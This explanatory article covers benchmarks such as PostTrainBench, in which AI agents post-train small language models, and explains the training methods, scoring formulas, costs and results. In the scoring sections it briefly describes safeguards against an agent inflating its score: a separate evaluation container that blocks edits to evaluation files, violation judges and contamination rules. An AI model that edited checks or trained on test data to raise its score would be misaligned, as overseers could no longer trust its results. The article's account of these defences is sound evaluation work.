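# Benchmarks for AI agents that post-train language models, and how they saturate

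## What is post-training, and what does an AI agent do when it takes the job over?

Post-training benchmarks test whether an AI system can do part of the work of building other AI systems. Researchers give an AI agent a computer, a time limit and a small language model that has completed only the first stage of its training, then measure how much the model improves. The best known of these tests is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives the agent ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with no human help.

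### Base models and what post-training adds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to improve its predictions on web pages, books and code. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has post-trained several openly published models, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (*Lecture 1*, an introduction for beginners).

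Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions, because it only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and an executive order on faith-based organisations, and ended up explaining that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. Both outputs contained the answer, but only Tülu's was in a form that a person or a marking script could use.

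Post-training is all the training after pretraining that makes a base model useful. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI redid essentially only the post-training of its small model OLMoE, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. He attributes such gains to elicitation, meaning that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. He says this describes light post-training well, but probably not the heavy reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now do. A ten-hour run on one GPU is very light post-training, so his explanation should apply to it.

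### The training methods

One arithmetic problem can illustrate most of the methods. A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How many minutes does the journey take? The answer is 145.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. An example would be the question followed by a worked solution ending in 145. As in pretraining, each token of the answer incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training shifts the weights to make the penalty smaller. But the text now consists entirely of requests and proper replies. A model can learn the question-and-answer format quite quickly from such text.

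Preference training starts from comparisons. For one prompt there are two answers, and a person or another model has marked one as better. Both might reach 145, say, one with clear steps and the other in a muddle. The older way of using such pairs was to train a separate reward model to predict the verdicts and then to optimise the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and minimises

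loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(better) / p_ref(better)) − log(p(worse) / p_ref(worse)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_ref is the probability under the frozen copy, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the reference and the worse one loses it. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight in each update.

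Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no model answers at all, only a way to mark attempts. For mathematics a program compares the final number, and for code it runs tests. The algorithm that matters here is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model answers the same question many times (16 times, in DeepSeek's case), each answer receives a reward r, and the algorithm scores it against its own group:

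advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the train problem end in 145 and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Two other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once. GRPO needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from.

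DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by this method alone, with no SFT first. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 16 answers per question, or some 5.3 million answers in total. The method needs so many answers partly because each reward carries little information. A reward of 0 shows that the answer of 165 was wrong, but not which line of the working contained the mistake.

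Distillation avoids this problem by training a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". In its simplest form, it is SFT on solutions written by the teacher. The AI company Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger reasoning model, and the student reached 60% on AIME 2024. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this kind of training to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a beginner will rarely reach. A student that makes a mistake early in a long solution soon faces situations that the teacher's solutions never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes its own solutions and the teacher grades every token. About 150 further training steps of this kind raised the same student's score to 70%.

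LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights to train and can be combined with any of the methods above. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the computer must hold extra numbers in memory for each one during training. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, up to a scaling constant, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the short side of B and A is 16, they hold 131,072 numbers in total, 128 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times and the GPU memory to a third.

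Whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the dataset outgrew what the small matrices could store. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even with matrices one number wide. These results make LoRA a sensible default for an agent with one GPU and a deadline.

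### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

An agent is a language model that works through tools, over many steps and without human help. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called a scaffold, turns that text into action. Rank and colleagues describe the scaffold as a loop that presents the conversation so far to the model, picks out any tool call in the reply, executes it, appends the result and starts again. For example, if the model writes a command to list the machine's GPUs, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation for the model to read on its next turn. The tools are mostly for reading and writing files, running shell commands and searching the web. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, the scaffold also compresses the older parts of a long session. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are scaffolds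 that programmers use every day for other work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. HumanEval, for instance, consists of Python functions with the body missing. The model gets the opening line and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The score is the share of functions that work on the first attempt.

In a benchmark like PostTrainBench, an agent has to improve a small base model, called the target model, on a test called the target benchmark. PostTrainBench has seven target benchmarks, including HumanEval. Each one measures the target model, and PostTrainBench uses the target model's scores to measure the agent.

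### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one run. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, working in Claude Code. Its task was to post-train the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, for the HumanEval benchmark. The agent received a page of instructions, a script for testing its model and a script for checking the time left, but no training data or starter code. It could choose its own method but was told not to train on the test questions.

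The agent wrote a seven-item to-do list and checked the time and the GPU. It then tested the base model on 20 HumanEval problems, and the model solved none.

Next it searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a training script that used SFT with LoRA. It gave the script a list of more than 70 function names from HumanEval and had it flag any training text that defined one of them. This was a precaution against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data.

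The agent then set the script to go through 203,178 examples twice, which would have taken almost 15 hours in a contest that lasts ten. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when the job was 38% done and the progress bar showed 9 hours to go. An engineer who checked the progress bar in the first half hour would probably have stopped the job then.

With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, went through them once instead of twice, and doubled the number of examples the GPU handled at a time. This time the training finished, but the test script crashed because the newly trained model lacked a file called preprocessor_config.json. The agent worked out that Gemma 3's loading software needs this settings file because the model takes images as well as text. It downloaded the file from the original model's page and reran the test, and the model solved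 28.7% of 150 problems.

The agent began its last attempt, two passes through 30,000 examples, with 48 minutes left. The score rose to 37.3%, or 56 problems out of 150, and the agent copied that model into place as its final version. The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. Claude cost $4.62 to use, while renting the GPU for the same period would have cost about $23 to $28 at the prices Rank and colleagues quote.

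The starting score of 0% comes from only 20 problems, but it is probably about right, since Rank and colleagues also tested this base model with a few worked examples in the prompt and measured 0.5%. The final score of 37.3% is well below what the developers' own post-training achieves. The official instruct models, which are the post-trained versions the developers released, average 71.5% on HumanEval across the four target models in PostTrainBench.

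The log contains hardly any new research ideas. The agent used the most ordinary method available, which is also the one agents choose most often. It spent its effort finding data, fitting the job into the time limit and repairing a broken file. A human engineer on such a project spends a good part of the week on the same kind of work.

### Why post-training serves as the test

Rank and colleagues wanted to know how far agents can automate AI research, and they give two main reasons for looking at post-training. First, standard tests can measure whether training improved the model, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's ideas were interesting. Second, the agent has to do the work from end to end. It must find the data, choose a method, write and debug the code, ration its time and deliver a working model, whereas earlier tests tended to set narrower tasks, such as replicating a published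 paper. Post-training can also improve a small model within hours on a single GPU, which is not enough to pretrain a useful model from scratch.

Post-training has also become a much larger part of AI companies' work. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk from November, shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. In these estimates, the share of computing power going to post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the share going to pretraining drops from 67% to 7%. Most of the computing power for post-training goes into work on a larger scale than the Gemma run. In the recipe that spread during 2026, a laboratory trains several specialist models, each with its own rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distils them into one model.

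## How does PostTrainBench set the task and compute its score?

PostTrainBench consists of 28 tasks like the Gemma run. In the original design of early 2026, Rank and colleagues paired each of four target models with each of seven target benchmarks. An agent works on each pair separately and has ten hours for each. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 changed parts of the original design.

The target models are the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. Rank and colleagues chose models of different sizes from different developers so that a good result would not depend on the quirks of one model.

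### What the agent may and may not do

Every run starts from the same conditions as the Gemma run. The machine comes with the usual training libraries and unrestricted internet access, but Rank and colleagues recommend no settings. The agent has to save its best version of the target model in a folder called final_model.

The agent may run the test script any number of times, on all the questions or only a few. Rank and colleagues ask anyone who contributes a new target benchmark to keep a test run to about 15 minutes on an H100, so checking takes little time compared with training. Because the script uses the real test questions, an agent that trains five versions and keeps the one with the highest score has slightly fitted its choice to the test.

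After the agent finishes, PostTrainBench runs the test again to get the official score, using a different container (a sealed-off software environment) from the one the agent trained in. According to hrdkbhatnagar (2026) in *Add Harbor Framework Support*, a developers' discussion in the benchmark's code repository, this prevents an agent from inflating its score by editing the evaluation files in its own workspace.

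The agent may not train on the test questions or answers, and it may not change the evaluation script or the templates that format the prompts. It may fine-tune only the model it received, so it can't download the official instruct model and start from there. The final model must run with the software that was on the machine at the start. An OpenAI model grades some of the tests, so the agent has an OpenAI API key, which it may use only through the evaluation script.

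PostTrainBench allows an agent to read the test questions and to train on similar datasets, provided these do not overlap with the test. The agent may also download and run other models. The rules don't forbid training on text written by a stronger downloaded model, so an agent could use distillation.

A run receives the base model's score if the judges that look for violations flag it or if it ends without a working model. An agent can score even lower by submitting a working model that performs worse than the base model. For example, the models that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking submitted averaged 14.8% on GSM8K, compared with 20.4% for the base models.

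### The seven target benchmarks

A program can check the answers in five of the seven tests. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems at the level of the train question in the previous section. AIME 2025 has 30 much harder problems from the school mathematics competition. PostTrainBench runs its tests in Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2025* documents the Inspect version of the AIME test, in which the model has to work step by step and finish with "ANSWER:" followed by its result. Only an exact match counts.

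GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. PostTrainBench uses a set of 448, each with four options, so random guessing gives about 25%. HumanEval is the set of unfinished Python functions from the Gemma run.

The fifth is BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can use software tools. The model gets a request and a description of a function, and must write the call that fulfils the request. For example, if the request is for the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5, and the function triangle_area takes a base and a height, the model should write triangle_area(base=10, height=5). Rank and colleagues use only BFCL's exec_simple part, and the argument values have to be exactly right. The model needs very little knowledge for this and mainly has to produce one rigid format without fail.

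The other two tests have no single right answer, so OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini grades the answers. In ArenaHard-Writing, the creative-writing part of the ArenaHard benchmark, it compares the target model's text with text from the official Qwen3-1.7B, so a score of 50 means the two models tie. HealthBench-Easy is a reduced version of OpenAI's HealthBench, in which a model gives health advice in a conversation and the grader checks the advice against a list of criteria. Rank and colleagues selected 245 conversations that have at least five turns, criteria for completeness, and no more than two criteria that deduct points.

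PostTrainBench prompts the target model the same way for every agent. The model sees no solved examples, except on GSM8K, where ten precede each question. Every question uses the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Rank and colleagues keep the prompting constant because they want to measure training, and a better prompt could raise the score without any training. This setup gives the base models very low scores. They average 8.5% on GPQA, far below random guessing, because they often fail to give an answer in the expected form.

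Rank and colleagues do apply the settings file in the submitted model's folder, which controls, for example, how much randomness goes into choosing each token. An agent can presumably tune these settings as well.

### From 28 results to one number

For each target benchmark, Rank and colleagues first average the agent's results over the four target models. They then combine the seven averages, using a fixed weight for each:

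w_i = [1 / (instruct_i − base_i)] / Σ_j [1 / (instruct_j − base_j)]

total = Σ_i w_i × score_i

Here base_i is the average score of the four base models on target benchmark i, and instruct_i is the average score of their official instruct models. Dividing by the sum makes the seven weights add up to 1. The published weights are 0.2265 for AIME 2025, 0.2246 for GPQA, 0.1841 for HealthBench-Easy, 0.1061 for HumanEval, 0.0936 for GSM8K, 0.0904 for ArenaHard-Writing and 0.0746 for BFCL. With these weights, the base models score 7.5 overall and the official instruct models score 51.1.

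Rank and colleagues describe the formula as giving more weight to harder benchmarks, meaning those where official post-training gained less. That is true of each percentage point. A point on AIME adds three times as much to the total as a point on BFCL. But points on BFCL are also three times as plentiful, since the official instruct models are 83.5 points above the base models there and only 27.5 points above them on AIME. The two effects cancel exactly, and the easiest way to see it is through the gap closed:

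gap closed_i = (score_i − base_i) / (instruct_i − base_i)

An untouched base model has closed 0% of the gap, and a model that equals the official one has closed 100%. Rearranged, the definition gives score_i = base_i + gap closed_i × (instruct_i − base_i). When this goes into the formula for the total, the gap in the score meets 1 divided by the same gap in the weight, and both disappear. The seven inverse gaps add up to 0.1605, and 1 / 0.1605 is 6.23, so

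total = 7.5 + 6.23 × (sum of the seven gaps closed) = 7.5 + 43.6 × (mean gap closed)

The 43.6 is the difference between 7.5 and 51.1. Closing any one of the seven gaps adds about 6.2 points, whether that means raising AIME from 2% to 29% or BFCL from 1.5% to 85%. In a plain average of the seven scores, the same AIME gain would add 3.9 points and the BFCL gain 11.9.

The equal treatment applies to the target benchmarks but not to the target models, because scores are averaged over models before the division. On AIME, the official version of Qwen3-4B scores 53% and that of Gemma-3-4B scores 10%. An agent that brought Qwen3-4B up to its official version's score would add about 2.8 points to the total, while doing the same for Gemma would add about 0.6. AIME is also a coarse measure because it has only 30 problems, so one more problem solved by one target model adds 0.19 points to the total.

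### A worked example

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex CLI, reached a total of 36.2. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent system for post-training, reprints Sol's results to two decimal places, which is precise enough to calculate how much each benchmark adds to the total. On HumanEval, for example, Sol's target models averaged 63.95%, against 12.81% for the base models and 71.49% for the official ones. Sol therefore closed 87% of the gap between the base and official models (51.14 / 58.68), which adds 5.4 of a possible 6.23 points to the total.

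| Target benchmark | Base models | Official instruct models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap closed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1.5 | 85.0 | 94.4 | 111% | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 71.5 | 64.0 | 87% | 5.4 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 | 78% | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 87.0 | 69.5 | 74% | 4.6 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 43.3 | 27.4 | 53% | 3.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 70.2 | 26.4 | 36% | 2.3 |
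| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 29.2 | 7.5 | 21% | 1.3 |
| Total | 7.5 | 51.1 | 36.2 | 66% (mean) | 28.7 |

With a total of 36.2, Sol had closed two thirds of the gap to the official instruct models. Its progress varied widely between tests. It scored higher than those models in function calling but had made little progress in competition mathematics.

Rank and colleagues remarked that BFCL dominated both the totals and the ranking of the agents they tested, although it has the smallest weight of the seven benchmarks. The breakdown helps explain this, because a benchmark's effect on the total depends on how much of its gap agents close, and on BFCL that ranges from none to more than 100%. The best of those agents, Claude Opus 4.6, had a total of 23.2, which is 15.7 points above the base models. BFCL contributed about 5.5 of those 15.7 points, while AIME, which has three times BFCL's weight, contributed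 less than one.

BFCL still decided places near the top in the summer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, totaled 32.9, 3.3 points behind Sol. It averaged 47% on BFCL to Sol's 94%, which accounts for 3.5 points of the total, so Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead on the other six tests together. Moonshot's Kimi K3, also in Claude Code, totaled 32.0. It averaged only 10% on BFCL and would have been about two points ahead of Sol on the rest. Because a gap between two agents' totals can come entirely from BFCL, it is worth checking that column before concluding that one is the better researcher.

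### What the official instruct models stand for

PostTrainBench uses the official instruct models' score of 51.1 as its human reference, but the formula does not cap scores at that level. The share of the gap closed on a test can exceed 100%, as Sol's 111% on BFCL does, and the surplus offsets shortfalls on other tests. Perfect scores on all seven tests would give a total of 100, almost 49 points above the official models. About 41 of those points are in AIME, GPQA and HealthBench-Easy. It is unclear whether a model with 4 billion weights could ever gain most of them.

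The comparison is uneven in both directions. The developers had far more resources. Rank and colleagues estimate that an official post-training pipeline uses thousands of GPU hours and expert teams who can make repeated attempts. They note on their leaderboard that the official models are not directly comparable for this reason.

The developers, however, had a much broader job. Google wanted Gemma to chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and behave safely. The same official Gemma is scored on all seven tests, while an agent submits a different Gemma for each test, and its score doesn't drop if the one for BFCL can no longer hold a conversation.

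This largely explains how an agent with ten hours can beat an official model at all. The first striking case was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's own version scores 67%. Rank and colleagues report that an agent also beat the official SmolLM3-3B, by 91% to 84%, even though Hugging Face had trained that model for tool use. The Gemma result alone could have been put down to Google not concentrating on function calling.

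The reference score also depends on what each developer prioritized. *TrainExplorer* lists scores on ArenaHard-Writing of 94.8 for the official Gemma-3-4B and 49.2 for the official SmolLM3-3B. On HealthBench-Easy, the official SmolLM3-3B reaches only 29.6, and Kimi K3 beat it with 34.9. Closing the whole gap to a reference that low is a modest achievement compared with closing it on AIME with Qwen3-4B.

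By November, agents were ahead on more than function calling. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training models to train other models, gives results for Qwen3-4B under version 1.2, which keeps the inverse-gap weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat the official model on ArenaHard-Writing (93.7 to 86.8), HumanEval (81.1 to 77.4) and, narrowly, HealthBench-Easy (53.9 to 52.7). It was a little behind on GSM8K, clearly behind on GPQA, and far behind on AIME (25.3 to 53.3). Its total was 53.7, against 61.2 for the official model. So agents have been passing the official models on one test after another, at very different times.

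Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interprets the total score as a sign of broad post-training competence because it covers four models and seven tests. That seems fair for the agent, which has to handle mathematics, code, writing and medicine. But the models it produces need not be broadly competent, because each run requires a model to be good at only one thing. The 51.1 is also not an estimate of what a skilled engineer would achieve under the agent's conditions. Estimating that would require testing engineers with the same ten hours and single GPU.

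### What a full evaluation costs

Rank and colleagues assume that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. Running all 28 pairs takes up to 280 GPU hours, which costs $700 to $840, or less if the agent stops early.

The fees for the agent's own model are extra and vary widely. For a full pass, they were under $35 for GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI, about $420 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The most expensive was Alibaba's Qwen3 Max at about $910, and its overall score of 7.4 was slightly below that of the unmodified base models.

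One pass with Opus 4.6 therefore costs between $1,300 and $1,600. Rank and colleagues ran each leading agent three times in its developer's own scaffold, which for Opus 4.6 costs roughly $3,900 to $4,800. To save money, they ran every other combination of model and scaffold only once.

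## Which other benchmarks ask agents to improve models, and what does each measure?

PostTrainBench lets agents choose the training method, and most choose SFT. A high total score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could build a pipeline for reinforcement learning (RL). The total also combines many skills, from finding data to managing time. Some other benchmarks from 2026 set tasks that favour RL, and some hold most of the pipeline constant so that the score depends on one skill. A few older benchmarks cover related tasks, such as making training code run faster.

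### Building a reinforcement learning pipeline

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and others, tests whether agents can design, write and run a complete RL pipeline. The team built it because existing tests were mostly static and SFT alone scored well on them. GSM8K, for example, is static because its questions never change, so an agent can collect good answers in advance and train the model to imitate them. In an interactive task, each action changes what the model sees next, so solutions collected in advance cannot cover every situation.

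The benchmark has six tasks on three levels. For each task, the agent receives a base model, data and instructions, and it submits trained models to a grading service until the budget runs out. On the first level, the data are static and a rule checks the answers. On the second, a judge scores the answers. On the third, the target model acts in an environment over many steps, and the agent has to collect these attempts and train the model on them while the model keeps changing.

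The most striking result came from ALFWorld, a third-level task in which the model plays a text game about household jobs, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge. One agent raised the model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%, which corresponds to 125 of the 134 games in ALFWorld's usual test set. (A revised version of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* from May gives the starting rate as 4.85%.) The agent ran a round of SFT, then used GRPO on the model's own attempts at the game.

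Running SFT before GRPO makes sense because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. At a 5% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 attempts fail completely (0.95^16), and a first round of SFT can make such groups much rarer.

On DeepSearchQA, where the model has to answer questions by searching the web, agents improved the score by only 2.75 points, which Chen and colleagues consider within the evaluation's noise. ALFWorld was also the only task on which online RL produced the best final model. On the other tasks, the best route was mostly supervised training, the pattern Chen and colleagues had tried to avoid. Scoring the finished model does not require agents to use RL, and SFT is often the sensible choice under a tight budget. Still, the ALFWorld run is direct evidence that an agent can get online RL to work, which a PostTrainBench total does not provide.

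The results also depended heavily on the agent's model. Within one scaffold, switching the model changed the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 percentage points. Some of that difference may be luck, since results on these tasks varied a lot between runs.

### Open-ended tasks with other targets or scores

Two more benchmarks give the agent about as much freedom as PostTrainBench does. *TREX*, an April 2026 paper on an agent system that explores training options as a branching tree, introduced one of them, FT-Bench. It has ten fine-tuning tasks from real research and industrial projects. Some come with a starting dataset, which the agent may extend or ignore, and for the others it has to build one from scratch. An agent can train on the many web imitations of a famous test like GSM8K, but a specialised industrial task probably has fewer, so finding data would be a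 larger part of the work.

The other is PostTrainBench-Lite, a cheaper variant that OpenAI introduced in the system card (the technical and safety report) for GPT-5.6. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, describe its rules. It keeps three of the four target models, leaving out Gemma, and four of the seven target benchmarks: AIME 2025, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval. That makes 12 pairs, with five hours for each. The score for a pair is

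reward = gap closed, cut off below 0 and above 1

and a run that breaks the rules gets 0.

Lite has no benchmark weights and measures each pair against that target model's own base and official scores. The full benchmark instead averages raw scores over the target models and applies one weight per test. Lite also caps each pair's contribution at 100%, so a surplus on one test cannot make up for a shortfall on another. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 111% on BFCL could contribute no more than 100%.

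Gao and colleagues tested several agents on both versions. They used a weaker GPU than the official one and gave the agents extra workflow instructions and ready-downloaded datasets, so their scores are best compared with each other. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 on the full benchmark and 53.0 on Lite, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4 and 62.9. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B scored 7.7 and 0.6. The untouched base models already score 7.5 on the full benchmark, so the Lite score makes it clearer how little Qwen3.5-9B improved them. However, Lite drops the science questions, the writing and the health advice, and a program can check the answers to all the remaining tasks.

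### Choosing the training data

The Gemma run's final score reflects the agent's engineering mishaps as well as its choice of data. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) object that PostTrainBench mixes research decisions with engineering, so nobody can tell which produced a score. Several benchmarks now handle the engineering for the agent.

Curation-Bench, from *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), restricts the agent the most, giving it control over only the training examples. In the main task, the agent assembles 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. An automatic check looks for overlap with the test questions. A standard program then trains the model and returns its scores on eight tests. The agent gets ten attempts, and the best one counts.

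| Training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average on eight tests | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten selections | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten selections | 32.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 examples, published methods ARDS and ICONS | 33.2 and 33.3 | 52% and 54% |
| 10,000 examples, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 33.7 | 59% |
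| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 | 100% |

Claude thus obtained 59% of the gain with 1.5% of the data. Since the agent had ten attempts, the fairest comparison is the best of ten random selections, which obtained 45% of the gain. The agent's judgement therefore added about 1.2 points over chance. PostTrainBench does not allow a similar calculation, because neither of its two reference levels, base models and official instruct models, shows what a mechanical recipe would achieve in the same ten hours.

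The lead over the published methods is even less convincing, because ICONS and ARDS each have a single score, whereas the agent could adjust its selection nine times after seeing results on the same eight tests.

Kang and colleagues also label each attempt by whether it tried a new kind of data selection and whether any evidence supported it. In one session that they print in full, Claude tried a new kind of selection in two of its ten attempts and mostly changed the proportions of the data sources in the rest. They then required the agent to cite a published method at each step and adapt it. Under this rule, it devised a policy of keeping the examples on which the model had the highest loss and filtering out those that were probably noise. The resulting dataset beat the published methods with a tenth as much data. Such a score evidently depends heavily on the agent's instructions as well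 as its model.

RSIBench-Data gives agents somewhat more to do, since they create the training data themselves and may change a few training settings. A hosted service from Thinking Machines does the training, always by SFT with LoRA. Because the service provides the hardware, the target model, a Qwen3.5 base model with 35 billion weights, can be much larger than in PostTrainBench. The six target benchmarks are also closer to what people now use language models for. Three are versions of SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real problems in software projects, and a fourth involves long tasks in a computer terminal. The other two are GPQA and AIME. Each run is limited to 16 hours and $500 of training.

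RSIBench-Data gives every agent the same teacher, Claude Opus 4.8, which can write example answers for it. The benchmark therefore mainly measures what an agent asks the teacher for, how it filters the answers, and how it responds when a trained model fails. At the end, the agent must pick one of its models before it sees the official result.

Meng and colleagues ran four agents on the six targets. In 14 of the 24 combinations (58%), the agent improved on its first valid attempt. But agents rarely stopped at their best result. Of the searches that continued past it, 78% ended with a worse model, and the rest only got back to the same level. GPT-5.6 Sol led on the terminal tasks, GPQA and AIME, while a different agent won each of the three SWE-bench versions. I would not read much into the ranking, since no agent led consistently.

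*AutoDataBench* (2026) covers more kinds of data work: repairing examples of tool use, organising material for search systems, and constructing data that add knowledge. Each kind of task has a fixed training method. Unlike Curation-Bench, it includes hidden tests in the final evaluation, so an agent gains less from fitting its data to the scores it has seen. It also requires the agent to predict the effect of its changes before training starts, because an agent that raises the score but predicts badly may have succeeded only by trying many changes.

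### Tests of neighbouring skills

*MLE-Bench*, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is older and broader. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The agent receives the data and submits predictions. Its score is the share of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal on the original leaderboard. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 40% of a small competition, or in the top 10% of one with a thousand teams or more.

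At launch, the best system, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, scored 16.9%. In February 2026, a system built around Google's Gemini 3 scored 64.4%, according to *Automating AI Research* by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Reported scores are higher on MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 easiest competitions. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each in under two hours, excluding training time. In May 2026, the team behind the agent framework Orze reported medals in 20 of the 22 (90.9%). That result came from a single run, but OpenAI's guidance in the *MLE-bench* code repository is to use at least three because agents' results vary so much. Lite scores are also a poor guide to scores on the full benchmark. Microsoft's *R&D-Agent*, an earlier leader, won medals in 51.5% of the Lite competitions but only 30.2% of all 75.

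MLE-bench involves a lot of model training, but mostly of models that classify or predict things, not general language models. Each task comes with data and a metric, whereas in PostTrainBench the agent has to find its own data.

RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in November 2024, has the most careful human baseline of these tests. It contains seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program for GPUs. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts under conditions close to those of the agents. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts gained more from additional time, and were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours in total. The agents ran on models from 2024, so this ranking is surely out of date. The experiment is still relevant to PostTrainBench because it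 shows that the time limit can determine whether people or agents score higher.

Two other benchmarks ask agents to speed up training without having to improve the trained model. The first is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of prediction accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. In June 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere turned the contest's past records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent starts from one record-holding script and must match the speed of the next record, with or without hints about the improvement. The reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. Newer models should do better, but the record-holding scripts are public and may be in their pretraining data.

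The second is a task that Anthropic gives its own models. The model receives code that trains a small language model using only a CPU, and has to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Clark, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Data Science Dojo, a company that runs training courses, reports 69.6 times for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. At these speed-ups, a one-hour training run would take about 21 minutes with Claude Opus 4, 69 seconds with Claude Mythos Preview and 52 seconds with Claude Mythos 5.

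Anthropic's human reference is that a researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4× speed-up. This does not mean that Mythos Preview was 13 times as good as a person, because later speed-ups are usually harder to find than early ones, and the reference does not cover how far the same researcher would get in a week.

### How the benchmarks compare

The human baselines in these benchmarks were set under different conditions. RE-Bench is the only one where people worked under roughly the same conditions as the agents. Kaggle competitors typically had weeks or months, and the developers of the official instruct models had far more computing power and a broader job. The table gives the most recent result discussed here for each benchmark, and the scores are not comparable across rows.

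| Benchmark | What the agent may change | What stays fixed | Budget | Score and result | Human baseline or other reference | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
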